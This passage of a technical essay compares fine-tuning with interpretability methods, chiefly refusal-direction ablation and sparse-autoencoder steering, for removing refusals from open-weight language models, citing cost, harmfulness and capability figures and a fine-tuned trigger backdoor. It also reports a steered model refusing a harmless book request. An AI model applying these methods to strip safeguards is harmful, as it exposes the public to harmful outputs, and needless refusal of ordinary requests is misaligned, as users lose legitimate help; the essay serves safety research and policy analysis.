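# Interpretability tools and attacks on language models, compared with fine-tuning

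## Why fine-tuning is the standard of comparison

A chat model such as Llama or Gemma learns in training to refuse certain requests, including those for help with weapons, malware or fraud. Training stores this behaviour in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, alter it and share the altered copy. In 2023, researchers showed that a little fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, is enough to remove the refusals.

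Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model while it computes. Their tools identify patterns in the model's internal numbers that are associated with a concept or behaviour, and some also let the user strengthen or suppress these patterns. Developers hope to use the tools to find and repair faults. An attacker could use them too, which raises the question of what, and how much, the attacker would gain beyond what fine-tuning already provides.

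A short argument leads to the answer "nothing":

1. Anyone who can read and edit a model's internal computations holds its weights.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model.
3. Fine-tuning already removes the safeguards, cheaply and without spoiling the model.
4. Once the safeguards are gone, tools for reading and editing the internals have nothing more to offer an attacker.

Interpretability therefore adds no new harm. The first two premises concern access and look almost true by definition, though the first has an exception. The third has to be settled by measurement. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth, which is easy to leave unstated.

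### Activations, features and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind report released with a large set of interpretability tools for the Gemma 2 models, describes this stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A change to the stream at one layer therefore reaches all the layers after it.

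A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept or a behaviour. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be such a direction, written as a vector of length 1. Steering replaces the activation $\mathbf{x}$, while the model runs, with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it, without changing the weights. The easiest way to get $\mathbf{d}$ is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the average activations. Researchers used such a contrast to isolate a refusal direction, and removing it makes a chat model stop refusing. This method requires knowing in advance what to look for.

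A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does away with that requirement. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and it finds the whole dictionary in one training run. It has two parts:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

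The encoder, on the left, turns an activation of $n$ numbers into a code $\mathbf{f}$ of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of the code to zero. In the version that Lieberum and colleagues train, each entry has its own learned threshold: above it the entry passes unchanged, below it the entry becomes zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each surviving entry by its dictionary direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds the results up. Training minimises

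$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0,$$

which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a charge of $\lambda$ for every non-zero entry in the code.

In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder measures how far an activation extends along each direction, all biases are zero, and all thresholds are 4.8. The activation (3, 4) gives the raw values 3, 4 and 5. Only the last exceeds the threshold, so the code is (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This reconstruction is exact, and the penalty is $\lambda$. The code (3, 4, 0) would reconstruct the activation equally well, but its penalty is $2\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. Real activations are seldom reconstructed exactly. For (3, 4.5), the same network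 returns (3.24, 4.32), with a squared error of 0.09.

Steering with an SAE means changing an entry of the code. Raising the third entry from 5 to 10 turns (3, 4) into (6, 8), which is the steering formula with $\alpha = 5$. The SAE's features are unlabeled, so a researcher or another language model has to look at the texts on which a feature is active and guess a label.

Training good SAEs takes a lot of computation. The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 of them, with over 30 million features in total, and the project used more than a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3. No attacker who only wants to remove refusals would train SAEs on that scale. In practice, the risk depends on what an attacker can do with SAEs that someone else has already trained and published.

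### What fine-tuning achieves

Fine-tuning starts from weights $\theta$ and looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the desired answers more probable. For examples with a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user's request $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$, it minimises

$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

Nobody has to know where in the model a behaviour sits. The optimiser changes whatever lowers the sum.

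The full $\Delta\theta$ for a large model takes a lot of memory, and people usually use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to reduce this. In a layer that computes $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}$, LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer computes $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x} + BA\mathbf{x}$. If $W$ is 8,192 × 8,192, it has about 67 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 have about 131,000 in total.

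LoRA and steering are more similar than they look. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $\mathbf{b}$ and $A$ a single row $\mathbf{a}$, so LoRA adds $(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}$, a push along one direction with a strength that depends on the input. Steering adds a push of constant strength, which anyone who holds the weights can make permanent by storing it as a bias term on a layer's output. So for a fixed steering vector, the fourth premise is nearly a theorem, in the sense that some change to the weights reproduces the vector's effect exactly. This does not establish whether training on examples would find that change, how much data it would need or what else it would alter.

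Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran the experiments that most later work cites. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights they had, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

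| Data used for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona, nothing harmful in them, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
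| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama. The last two rows caused the most surprise because Alpaca and Dolly are collections of harmless tasks, and a customer who trained a model on them would weaken its refusals without intending to. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose its safety training as it learns something new, or that being more helpful may conflict with refusing.

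In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a model's large size did not protect it. Using one GPU and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data, they fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model to refuse only 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set. Of a second set of 783 questions, which GPT-4 generated from seed prompts they had written, the original model refused 744 and the fine-tuned model refused 5. The model kept its general abilities, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, going from 0.62 to 0.63. They counted most refusals by matching stock phrases, which shows whether a model has stopped declining but not much about how good its answers are.

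The price then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70B model in 45 minutes for under $2.50, using standard methods on a single GPU. Newer methods cut the times to one minute and 30 minutes, respectively. The result fits in a file under 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can attach to it. One of the newer methods, called ORTHO, removes a refusal direction from the weights. The paper's comparison of fine-tuning methods therefore already included a technique from interpretability.

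Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning, with limited success so far. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that inventors of these defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. Even if a defence held for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome it. Casper and colleagues are also unsure whether having to collect training data would hinder an attacker much. As far as they know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

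*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measurement. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, and searched over 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. It excluded any setting that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack still raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, a form of fine-tuning whose examples pair harmful answers with phrasing people use to trick chatbots. This is very strong evidence for the third premise, but it concerns refusals. The premise looks different when a developer has tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself.

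### Who can use which tools

The argument treats "the attacker" as one person with one level of access. There are three to consider.

An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model, steer it, train or download an SAE, compute gradients, and remove any filter the developer put around the model. All of this happens on the attacker's own machine, where no company can monitor or stop it. The first two premises are true for this attacker.

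A customer of a fine-tuning service has less control than the phrase "can fine-tune" suggests. In their experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues controlled only the data and the number of passes over it, and never saw the model's weights or activations. The company could inspect the data, mix in its own examples and test the model before handing it over. Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Inspection was less effective, as none of the moderation systems they tried flagged the ten examples of the obedient persona. Qi and colleagues shared their findings with OpenAI before publication, so the service may have changed since.

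An attacker who can only send prompts to a model can neither fine-tune nor steer it. Interpretability could still help this attacker indirectly, if someone with the weights of another model used its internals to design prompts that worked on both. Fine-tuning one's own copy of Llama does not change a model on someone else's server, so the argument would not cover such prompts. The first premise does not account for them because it is only about who can use the tools.

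The first premise also has a counterexample. In December 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire opened Ember, a hosted interpretability service that it describes as the first of its kind. Customers could turn the features of Llama 3.3 70B up and down over the internet without having the model's weights. Goodfire filtered inputs and outputs and removed features linked to harmful content. Ember added little new risk, because Meta had already published the model's weights and any serious attacker could download them. The same service for a closed model would add more risk, because it would let outsiders edit the activations of a model they cannot freely fine-tune.

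### What the makers of the tools have said

Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade, make almost the same argument as the one above in *A "Scaling Monosemanticity" Explainer* (2024), which grew out of conversations with policymakers. It discusses Anthropic's use of an SAE to find and steer features in one of its Claude models. They note that the method needs the full weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model. For open models, they argue, cheap fine-tuning already removes the safety training, so the method brings "no new risks".

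In their next sentence, they warn that advances in interpretability could make open-weight models more capable at hacking and in other risky areas. That is a new risk, so it fits with the rest of their argument only if "no new risks" refers only to the removal of safeguards. In that case, the fourth premise fails for an attacker who wants a more skilful model as well as a compliant one. They cite no experiment, so the warning is a conjecture. They also expected feature dictionaries to make fine-tuning datasets unnecessary, and to make adapting a model easier within a year or two. This would have helped little with removing refusals even then, because ten examples had been enough in 2023. It could help more with behaviours that take thousands of examples to teach.

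Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind ended their 2024 report with a list of problems they hoped others would work on. The list includes detecting or fixing jailbreaks (methods that make a model answer what it was trained to refuse) and helping to find new ones. The second item is meant to help red-teamers, who attack a model in order to report its weaknesses, but it also implies that an SAE might find attacks that other methods miss. In the heading above these items, Lieberum and colleagues ask for comparison with "fair baselines". For an attacker who has the model's weights, that baseline can only be fine-tuning.

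Goodfire also saw little added risk, but for a different reason. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, did not believe that publishing SAEs for the leading open models of the day "meaningfully affects risks" such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. This reason will no longer apply once open models can do serious damage, whereas Palisade's holds however capable the models become, as long as fine-tuning keeps working. Goodfire said it would keep tracking the risk.

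Goodfire later released its SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B for anyone to download. According to the model card for the 70B SAE, Goodfire removed "toxic features" before the release and offered access to safety researchers on request. If the four premises hold, this precaution protected nobody, since everyone who could use the download could also fine-tune Llama. The precaution makes sense if Goodfire doubted one of the premises, or preferred not to distribute labelled features that could be used to produce harmful content.

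The most recent large release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025), extended the collection to every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and included versions for the chat models. The announcement presents the tools as a way to study jailbreaks and refusal and to build protections against them. It does not mention finding new jailbreaks as a use, although the 2024 list did. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the company's interpretability team had by then made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

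These statements are judgements, mostly by people with a tool to release. None is based on a direct comparison between an attack with an SAE and an attack by fine-tuning.

### Four meanings of "beyond fine-tuning"

An attack can go beyond fine-tuning in four ways, and an experiment that demonstrates one of them may say nothing about the others.

The most demanding test is to achieve a result that fine-tuning cannot. The findings of Hossain and colleagues leave little room for this with ordinary refusals. The cases to examine are models that are especially resistant to fine-tuning, models that have lost the knowledge an attacker wants, and models whose weights the attacker does not have.

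An interpretability-based attack might also reach the same result as fine-tuning with less money or data. But fine-tuning already needs very little of either, and the amounts are still falling. *Fool's Gold* (2026), in its survey of the field, lists a method called GRP-Obliteration that removes a model's safety training by reinforcement learning from one unlabelled prompt and leaves its usefulness intact. An interpretability method can hardly use less data than that. It can use less computation, since an edit to activations or weights needs no training run, but fine-tuning costs only a few dollars, so the saving would change almost no attacker's choice of method.

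It is less clear whether fine-tuning or interpretability-based attacks do more damage to the model's other abilities. An attacker wants a model that complies and is still capable. Hossain and colleagues found that if they ignored the loss of ability, some attacks produced models that scored as harmful but were too weak to be of much practical help. Steering has this problem as well. When McGrath and colleagues turned up a feature for talking like a pirate in Llama 3.3 70B and asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy, most facts were still right at a strength of 0.6, many were wrong at 1, and all were wrong at 1.4. The language model that graded the answers still gave high marks. A claim that an attack does little damage therefore depends on how well the model's abilities were tested.

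Finer control is the hardest of the four to measure and perhaps the most natural to expect from interpretability. Fine-tuning is imprecise. In the Alpaca and Dolly results, people who wanted a better assistant also got a less safe one, and safety declined more in categories such as malware and fraud than in others. Someone who can identify a feature can try to change only that feature. This precision has little value for an attacker who just wants to remove refusals. It would be more useful to someone who wanted a model to look normal in all but one respect, such as writing code with errors that it conceals, which Ryzhenkov and Volkov listed among the things that adjusting features could cause. Fine-tuning can also plant hidden behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with a three-word trigger and 100 refusals without it. The resulting model had a harmfulness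 rate of 4.2% on plain requests and 63.3% on requests with the trigger.

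## Removing refusal with a single direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., NeurIPS 2024) contains the first direct comparison between fine-tuning and an attack from interpretability research. In each of the 13 open-weight chat models they studied, Arditi and colleagues found one direction whose removal largely stops the model from refusing. In an appendix, they also fine-tuned one of these models for the same purpose.

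*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in April 2024, describes research that began as a search for a "refusal circuit", not as an attempt to build an attack. The circuit would consist of the neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that together produce a refusal. The team found its rough outline but learned little from it. They then tried a coarser hypothesis, that many different harmful requests activate one feature in the residual stream, and that this feature puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

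### Finding the direction

The recipe starts with 128 harmful instructions, drawn from public test sets such as AdvBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. It needs no answers to any of them. Before a chat model reads an instruction, software wraps it in a template, which ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. At those tokens the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written a word. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on every instruction and recorded the residual stream at each layer $l$ and each of these final positions $i$. They averaged the recordings for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

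$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t).$$

Details that vary from one harmful request to the next tend to average out, leaving the average difference between the two sets. Dividing $\mathbf{r}$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. In two dimensions, suppose the harmful instructions average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). Then $\mathbf{r}$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.6, 0.8).

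This yields one candidate for every combination of layer and position, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 candidates, many of them useless. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They measured how much removing each candidate lowered the probability that the model would begin a refusal, whether adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions, and how much removing it changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. They chose the candidate that lowered refusal most without failing either of the other two tests. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only suppress the opening words of a refusal.

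The method includes a very small search. It computes no gradients, and the only free choices are a layer and a position, which a program can try one after another.

### Removing it

Ablation subtracts from each activation whatever part of it lies along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

The product $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is the distance that $\mathbf{x}$ extends along the direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $\mathbf{x}$ = (3, 1), it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) from $\mathbf{x}$ leaves $\mathbf{x}'$ = (1.44, −1.08). Nothing along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ remains, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.

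Ablation is steering with a strength that adjusts to each token, $\alpha = -\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$. A constant strength of −2.6 would have had the same effect on this activation, but it would also have given a component of −2.6 to any activation with no component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, whereas ablation leaves such an activation unchanged.

The two averages from the toy example show why ablation could stop refusals. It moves both the harmful average, (4, 5), and the harmless average, (1, 1), to (0.16, −0.12). Any pair of averages would also end up at a shared point, because they differ only by $\mathbf{r}$ and ablation removes everything along $\mathbf{r}$. Individual prompts still differ in other directions, so the model may well retain some information about which requests are harmful. But if a later layer uses the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ to determine whether the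 model refuses, that component is now zero for every prompt.

Later layers could write the direction back into the residual stream, so Arditi and colleagues apply the subtraction at every layer and every token, always with the same $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$.

### The same edit in the weights

As described so far, ablation is something one does to a model while it runs. It can equally be a permanent change to the weights, and the proof is short. Each component that adds to the residual stream computes an output $W\mathbf{a}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the component's internal result and $W$ its output matrix. Ablating that output gives

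$$(I - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top})\,W\mathbf{a} = (W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}W)\,\mathbf{a} = W'\mathbf{a}.$$

We can therefore replace $W$ with $W'$ once and leave the activations alone. For example, if (3, 1) is a column of $W$, the same column of $W'$ is (1.44, −1.08). The edit has to cover every matrix that writes to the stream: the token embeddings, which supply its starting value, and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. It also has to cover any position embeddings and output biases. The stream then starts with no component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and no layer adds one. Each layer receives the same input as under ablation and so produces the same output. The edited model therefore gives the same answers as the model with ablated activations, apart from rounding.

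The size of the change matters for the comparison with fine-tuning. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

$$W' - W = -\hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}W),$$

a single column multiplied by a single row. This has exactly the form of a LoRA update at rank 1, with $B = -\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and $A = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}W$. A person who fine-tunes these matrices with LoRA, even at the lowest possible rank, is searching a set of models that contains the ablated one.

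Anyone who holds the weights could, in principle, use training to produce any model that ablation can produce. Ablation's advantage, if it has one, must be that it takes fewer resources, changes less of the model's other behavior, or is easier to find. The edit is compact. The residual stream in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so anyone who already has the model can reproduce the entire attack from a list of 4,096 numbers, or a few kilobytes of data.

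### Results on 13 models

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set that covers ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. They checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and used Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, to label it safe or unsafe. Removing the direction made all the models refuse much less and give many more unsafe answers.

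The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, adding the direction at a single layer while the models answered harmless requests, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, citing ethical reasons. This is a useful check on the main result, because removing the direction might have reduced refusals merely by damaging the models. If so, it would be surprising for adding the same vector to produce fluent refusals of harmless requests.

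"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" compares the edit with other jailbreaks on HarmBench, a larger public test that uses a classifier to check whether an answer carries out the harmful request. The edited Qwen 7B carried out 79.2% of requests. The edited Llama-2 7B carried out 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without one.

Meta's default system prompt for Llama 2 tells the model at some length to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, and ablation does not stop the model from following instructions. The model therefore probably has more than one way of arriving at a refusal, and the direction accounts for the one it uses when nobody has asked it to be careful. This would explain the large gap. It limits the claim in the paper's title but hardly limits the attack, because a person who holds the weights also writes the system prompt and can leave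 it empty. The relevant figure for this attacker is 79.9%. Qi and colleagues reached almost the same rate on this model with 100 harmful examples, but the two teams used different requests and judges, so the agreement means little.

Arditi and colleagues then tested how the edit affected the models' other abilities. Most scores barely changed on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). But the edited models scored consistently lower on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Many of its questions touch on conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, and a model that has lost its reluctance to endorse dubious claims on these topics may answer less accurately.

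### Ablation beside LoRA

To test whether ablation gives an attacker any advantage over fine-tuning, Arditi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA. Training took about ten minutes on one GPU and was also very effective at removing refusals. They emphasise that fine-tuning needed harmful instructions together with harmful answers for the model to imitate, whereas ablation needed only the instructions.

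*Badllama 3*, which Palisade published two weeks after the paper, offers a closer look at the same pair of attacks. It set two kinds of fine-tuning beside ablation on Llama 3, and for the ablated models it used weights that Arditi and colleagues had supplied. One kind of fine-tuning was QLoRA, which is LoRA on a compressed copy of the model. The other was ReFT, which trains a small correction to the activations in place of a change to the weights. These are the figures for the 8B model, in per cent:

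| Test | Original | QLoRA | ReFT | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: chemical and biological | 3.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| HarmBench: cybercrime | 17.9 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 94.0 |
| HarmBench: illegal activities | 3.1 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 90.8 |
| HarmBench: harassment | 0.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| HarmBench: misinformation | 23.1 | 96.9 | 92.3 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench: general harm | 13.6 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 86.4 |
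| HarmBench: copyright | 27.0 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 58.0 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 56.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 76.0 | 67.6 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.1 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

Excluding copyright, ablation beats QLoRA in two of the harmful categories, loses in two and ties in two. The leads are also small. For example, the percentages in the chemical and biological row are consistent with a set of 56 requests, of which the ablated model answered 55 and the QLoRA model 54. These results give an attacker no reason to prefer either method.

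The copyright row looks odd because HarmBench scores it differently. A model succeeds there only if it reproduces the protected text correctly, which depends on what it has memorised. Ablation did not change this score, as expected, because it changes what the model is willing to do but adds no knowledge.

The case for ablation is slightly stronger on the model's other abilities. It lost fewer points than QLoRA in arithmetic, and on the 70B model it lost none (92.5% against 91.6% for the original, where QLoRA fell to 87.0%). On MMLU, ablation gave the 8B model its lowest score. *Badllama 3* used shortened versions of these tests, which estimate the full scores from a small sample of questions, so differences of a few points may well be noise. TruthfulQA scores fell under all three methods on both sizes of model, so the loss probably comes from removing refusals by any method rather than from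 ablation in particular.

These numbers have two weaknesses. The classifier looks for an attempt to comply, and Volkov warns in *Badllama 3* that a model could score well with poor answers. He also used ready-made ablated weights, so the table compares finished models and leaves out the work of finding the direction. Later work gives stronger evidence that ablation has smaller side effects. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmful answers reduced the general ability of two newer models far more than ablation did.

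Ablation is the simplest way to remove refusal without using harmful answers, but fine-tuning can also do without them. Not needing them does save work. For QLoRA, Volkov used two sets of questions and answers that earlier projects had produced, one of about 18,000 pairs and one of about 5,000. But the ten obedient-persona examples that Qi and colleagues used for fine-tuning in 2023 contained no harmful answers. Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning to train models on harmful prompts alone, with a second model grading the answers, and reached nearly the maximum harmfulness score.

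### How far the attack lowered the bar

Arditi and colleagues put the cost of removing refusals from a 70B model at under $5. They conclude that the method only "marginally lowers the bar" for an attacker, because it was already common knowledge that cheap fine-tuning could do the same. The April preview adds that every chat model in the study had a public base version, from before any safety training. Anyone who wanted a model that had never learned to refuse could download one, though a base model is harder to use as an assistant.

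Removing refusal with a single direction cost at most $5 for a 70B model, compared with the budget of up to $200 that Lermen and colleagues had in 2023 for fine-tuning a model of the same size. But fine-tuning had become cheaper too. Volkov's price for Llama 3 70B was under $2.50, assuming the data was already available. Because the $5 and the $2.50 are both upper limits, they do not show which method was cheaper. Volkov also fine-tuned the 8B model in 30 minutes on a free GPU from Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser.

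The verdict seems too modest about how easy the method is to use. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later added a retrospective to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. He had thought publication was clearly harmless because anyone who really wanted a jailbroken model would fine-tune one. By the time he wrote the retrospective, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, held about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, and three of these had more than 100,000 downloads each. He concludes that he was wrong and that "there was real demand". He guesses that people chose ablation because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because others had written good software and tutorials for it. These advantages matter most to hobbyists with little hardware.

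*Badllama 3* contains another sign of the same preference. To show how fast free jailbreaks appear, Volkov notes that a high-quality one for Llama 3 70B came out 20 days after the model. He links to an abliterated model, so at least one capable person who was free to use any method had chosen abliteration within weeks of the preview.

Nanda thinks the popularity of ablation adds little or no risk, and his reason is a good one. Once one person uploads a jailbroken copy, everyone else can download it, however hard it was to make, and he expects that jailbroken open models would have been available either way. The 5,000 uploads don't show how many of their makers would otherwise have fine-tuned a model and how many would have done nothing. They probably do reflect a wider choice of models, in more sizes, with refusals removed sooner after release. For a determined attacker who wants one particular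 model, "marginally" is a fair description of how much easier ablation made jailbreaking, and may even overstate it. Ablation made a considerably bigger difference for the much larger group of people with a passing interest and no experience of training models.

### Is a difference of two averages an interpretability tool?

If ablation is not an interpretability method, comparing it with fine-tuning does not show what interpretability tools give an attacker. This objection has some merit, because the method finds no circuit and explains no step of the computation. It takes two labelled sets of prompts, subtracts their average activations, and keeps whichever candidate direction works best on a validation set. A statistician might describe this as fitting a very simple linear classifier and then deleting what the classifier found. Arditi and colleagues do not claim to know what the direction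 means. They call it the refusal direction for convenience and acknowledge in the preview that it may represent "harm", "danger" or something with no clear interpretation.

Their caution was justified, because a contrast between harmful and harmless instructions picks up anything that differs between the two sets, and a request's harmfulness is distinct from the decision to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two findings that complicate the original result. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal and showed that a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that each control refusal, so the single direction of 2024 may be one choice among many. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct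 directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much. These findings don't invalidate the attack, which needs only one direction that works. Researchers still use the recipe. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the sensible change of comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it did not.

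The border with fine-tuning is also thinner than the names suggest. ReFT, one of the two training methods in *Badllama 3*, learns a correction of the form

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + R^{\top}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b} - R\mathbf{x}),$$

in which $R$, $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are all trained and $W$ is a small new matrix, not one of the model's own. Set $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to zero, let $R$ be the single row $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}$, and the formula becomes $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, which is ablation. The edit is the same kind of object in both cases. What differs is how one finds it, by gradient descent on examples or by looking at where the model's activations for two kinds of prompt lie.

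That second route makes it reasonable to count ablation as interpretability, though of the simplest kind. Ablation depends on the idea that models represent concepts as directions and that later layers act on them. The idea implied that one vector would both remove refusals and cause them, and this prediction held in 13 models. Nanda points out that neither the idea nor steering vectors were new in 2024, and that he already took it as standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. He thinks the paper was appealing because it showed something useful and hard to fake that interpretability makes easy.

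Refusal was also an unusually easy behaviour to target. Anyone can name it, collect a few hundred prompts that trigger it and a few hundred that don't, and see immediately whether an edit has worked. An attacker who doesn't know in advance what to contrast has to use sparse autoencoders instead.

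## The same comparison on larger and newer models

Arditi et al. and Volkov compared fine-tuning with ablation only on Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. Since then, researchers have tried both methods on more models, developers have published models with newer safety training, and fine-tuning now needs even less data. Any of these could have overturned the conclusion that ablation makes an attack only marginally easier.

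### Fine-tuning and ablation on the same models

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied how much more dangerous an open model becomes when someone removes its safeguards, a difference they call the safety gap. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

The researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 51 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. They trained other copies on either 50 or 1,000 safe examples, to imitate a user who means no harm. For ablation, they edited the weights using the method of Arditi and colleagues.

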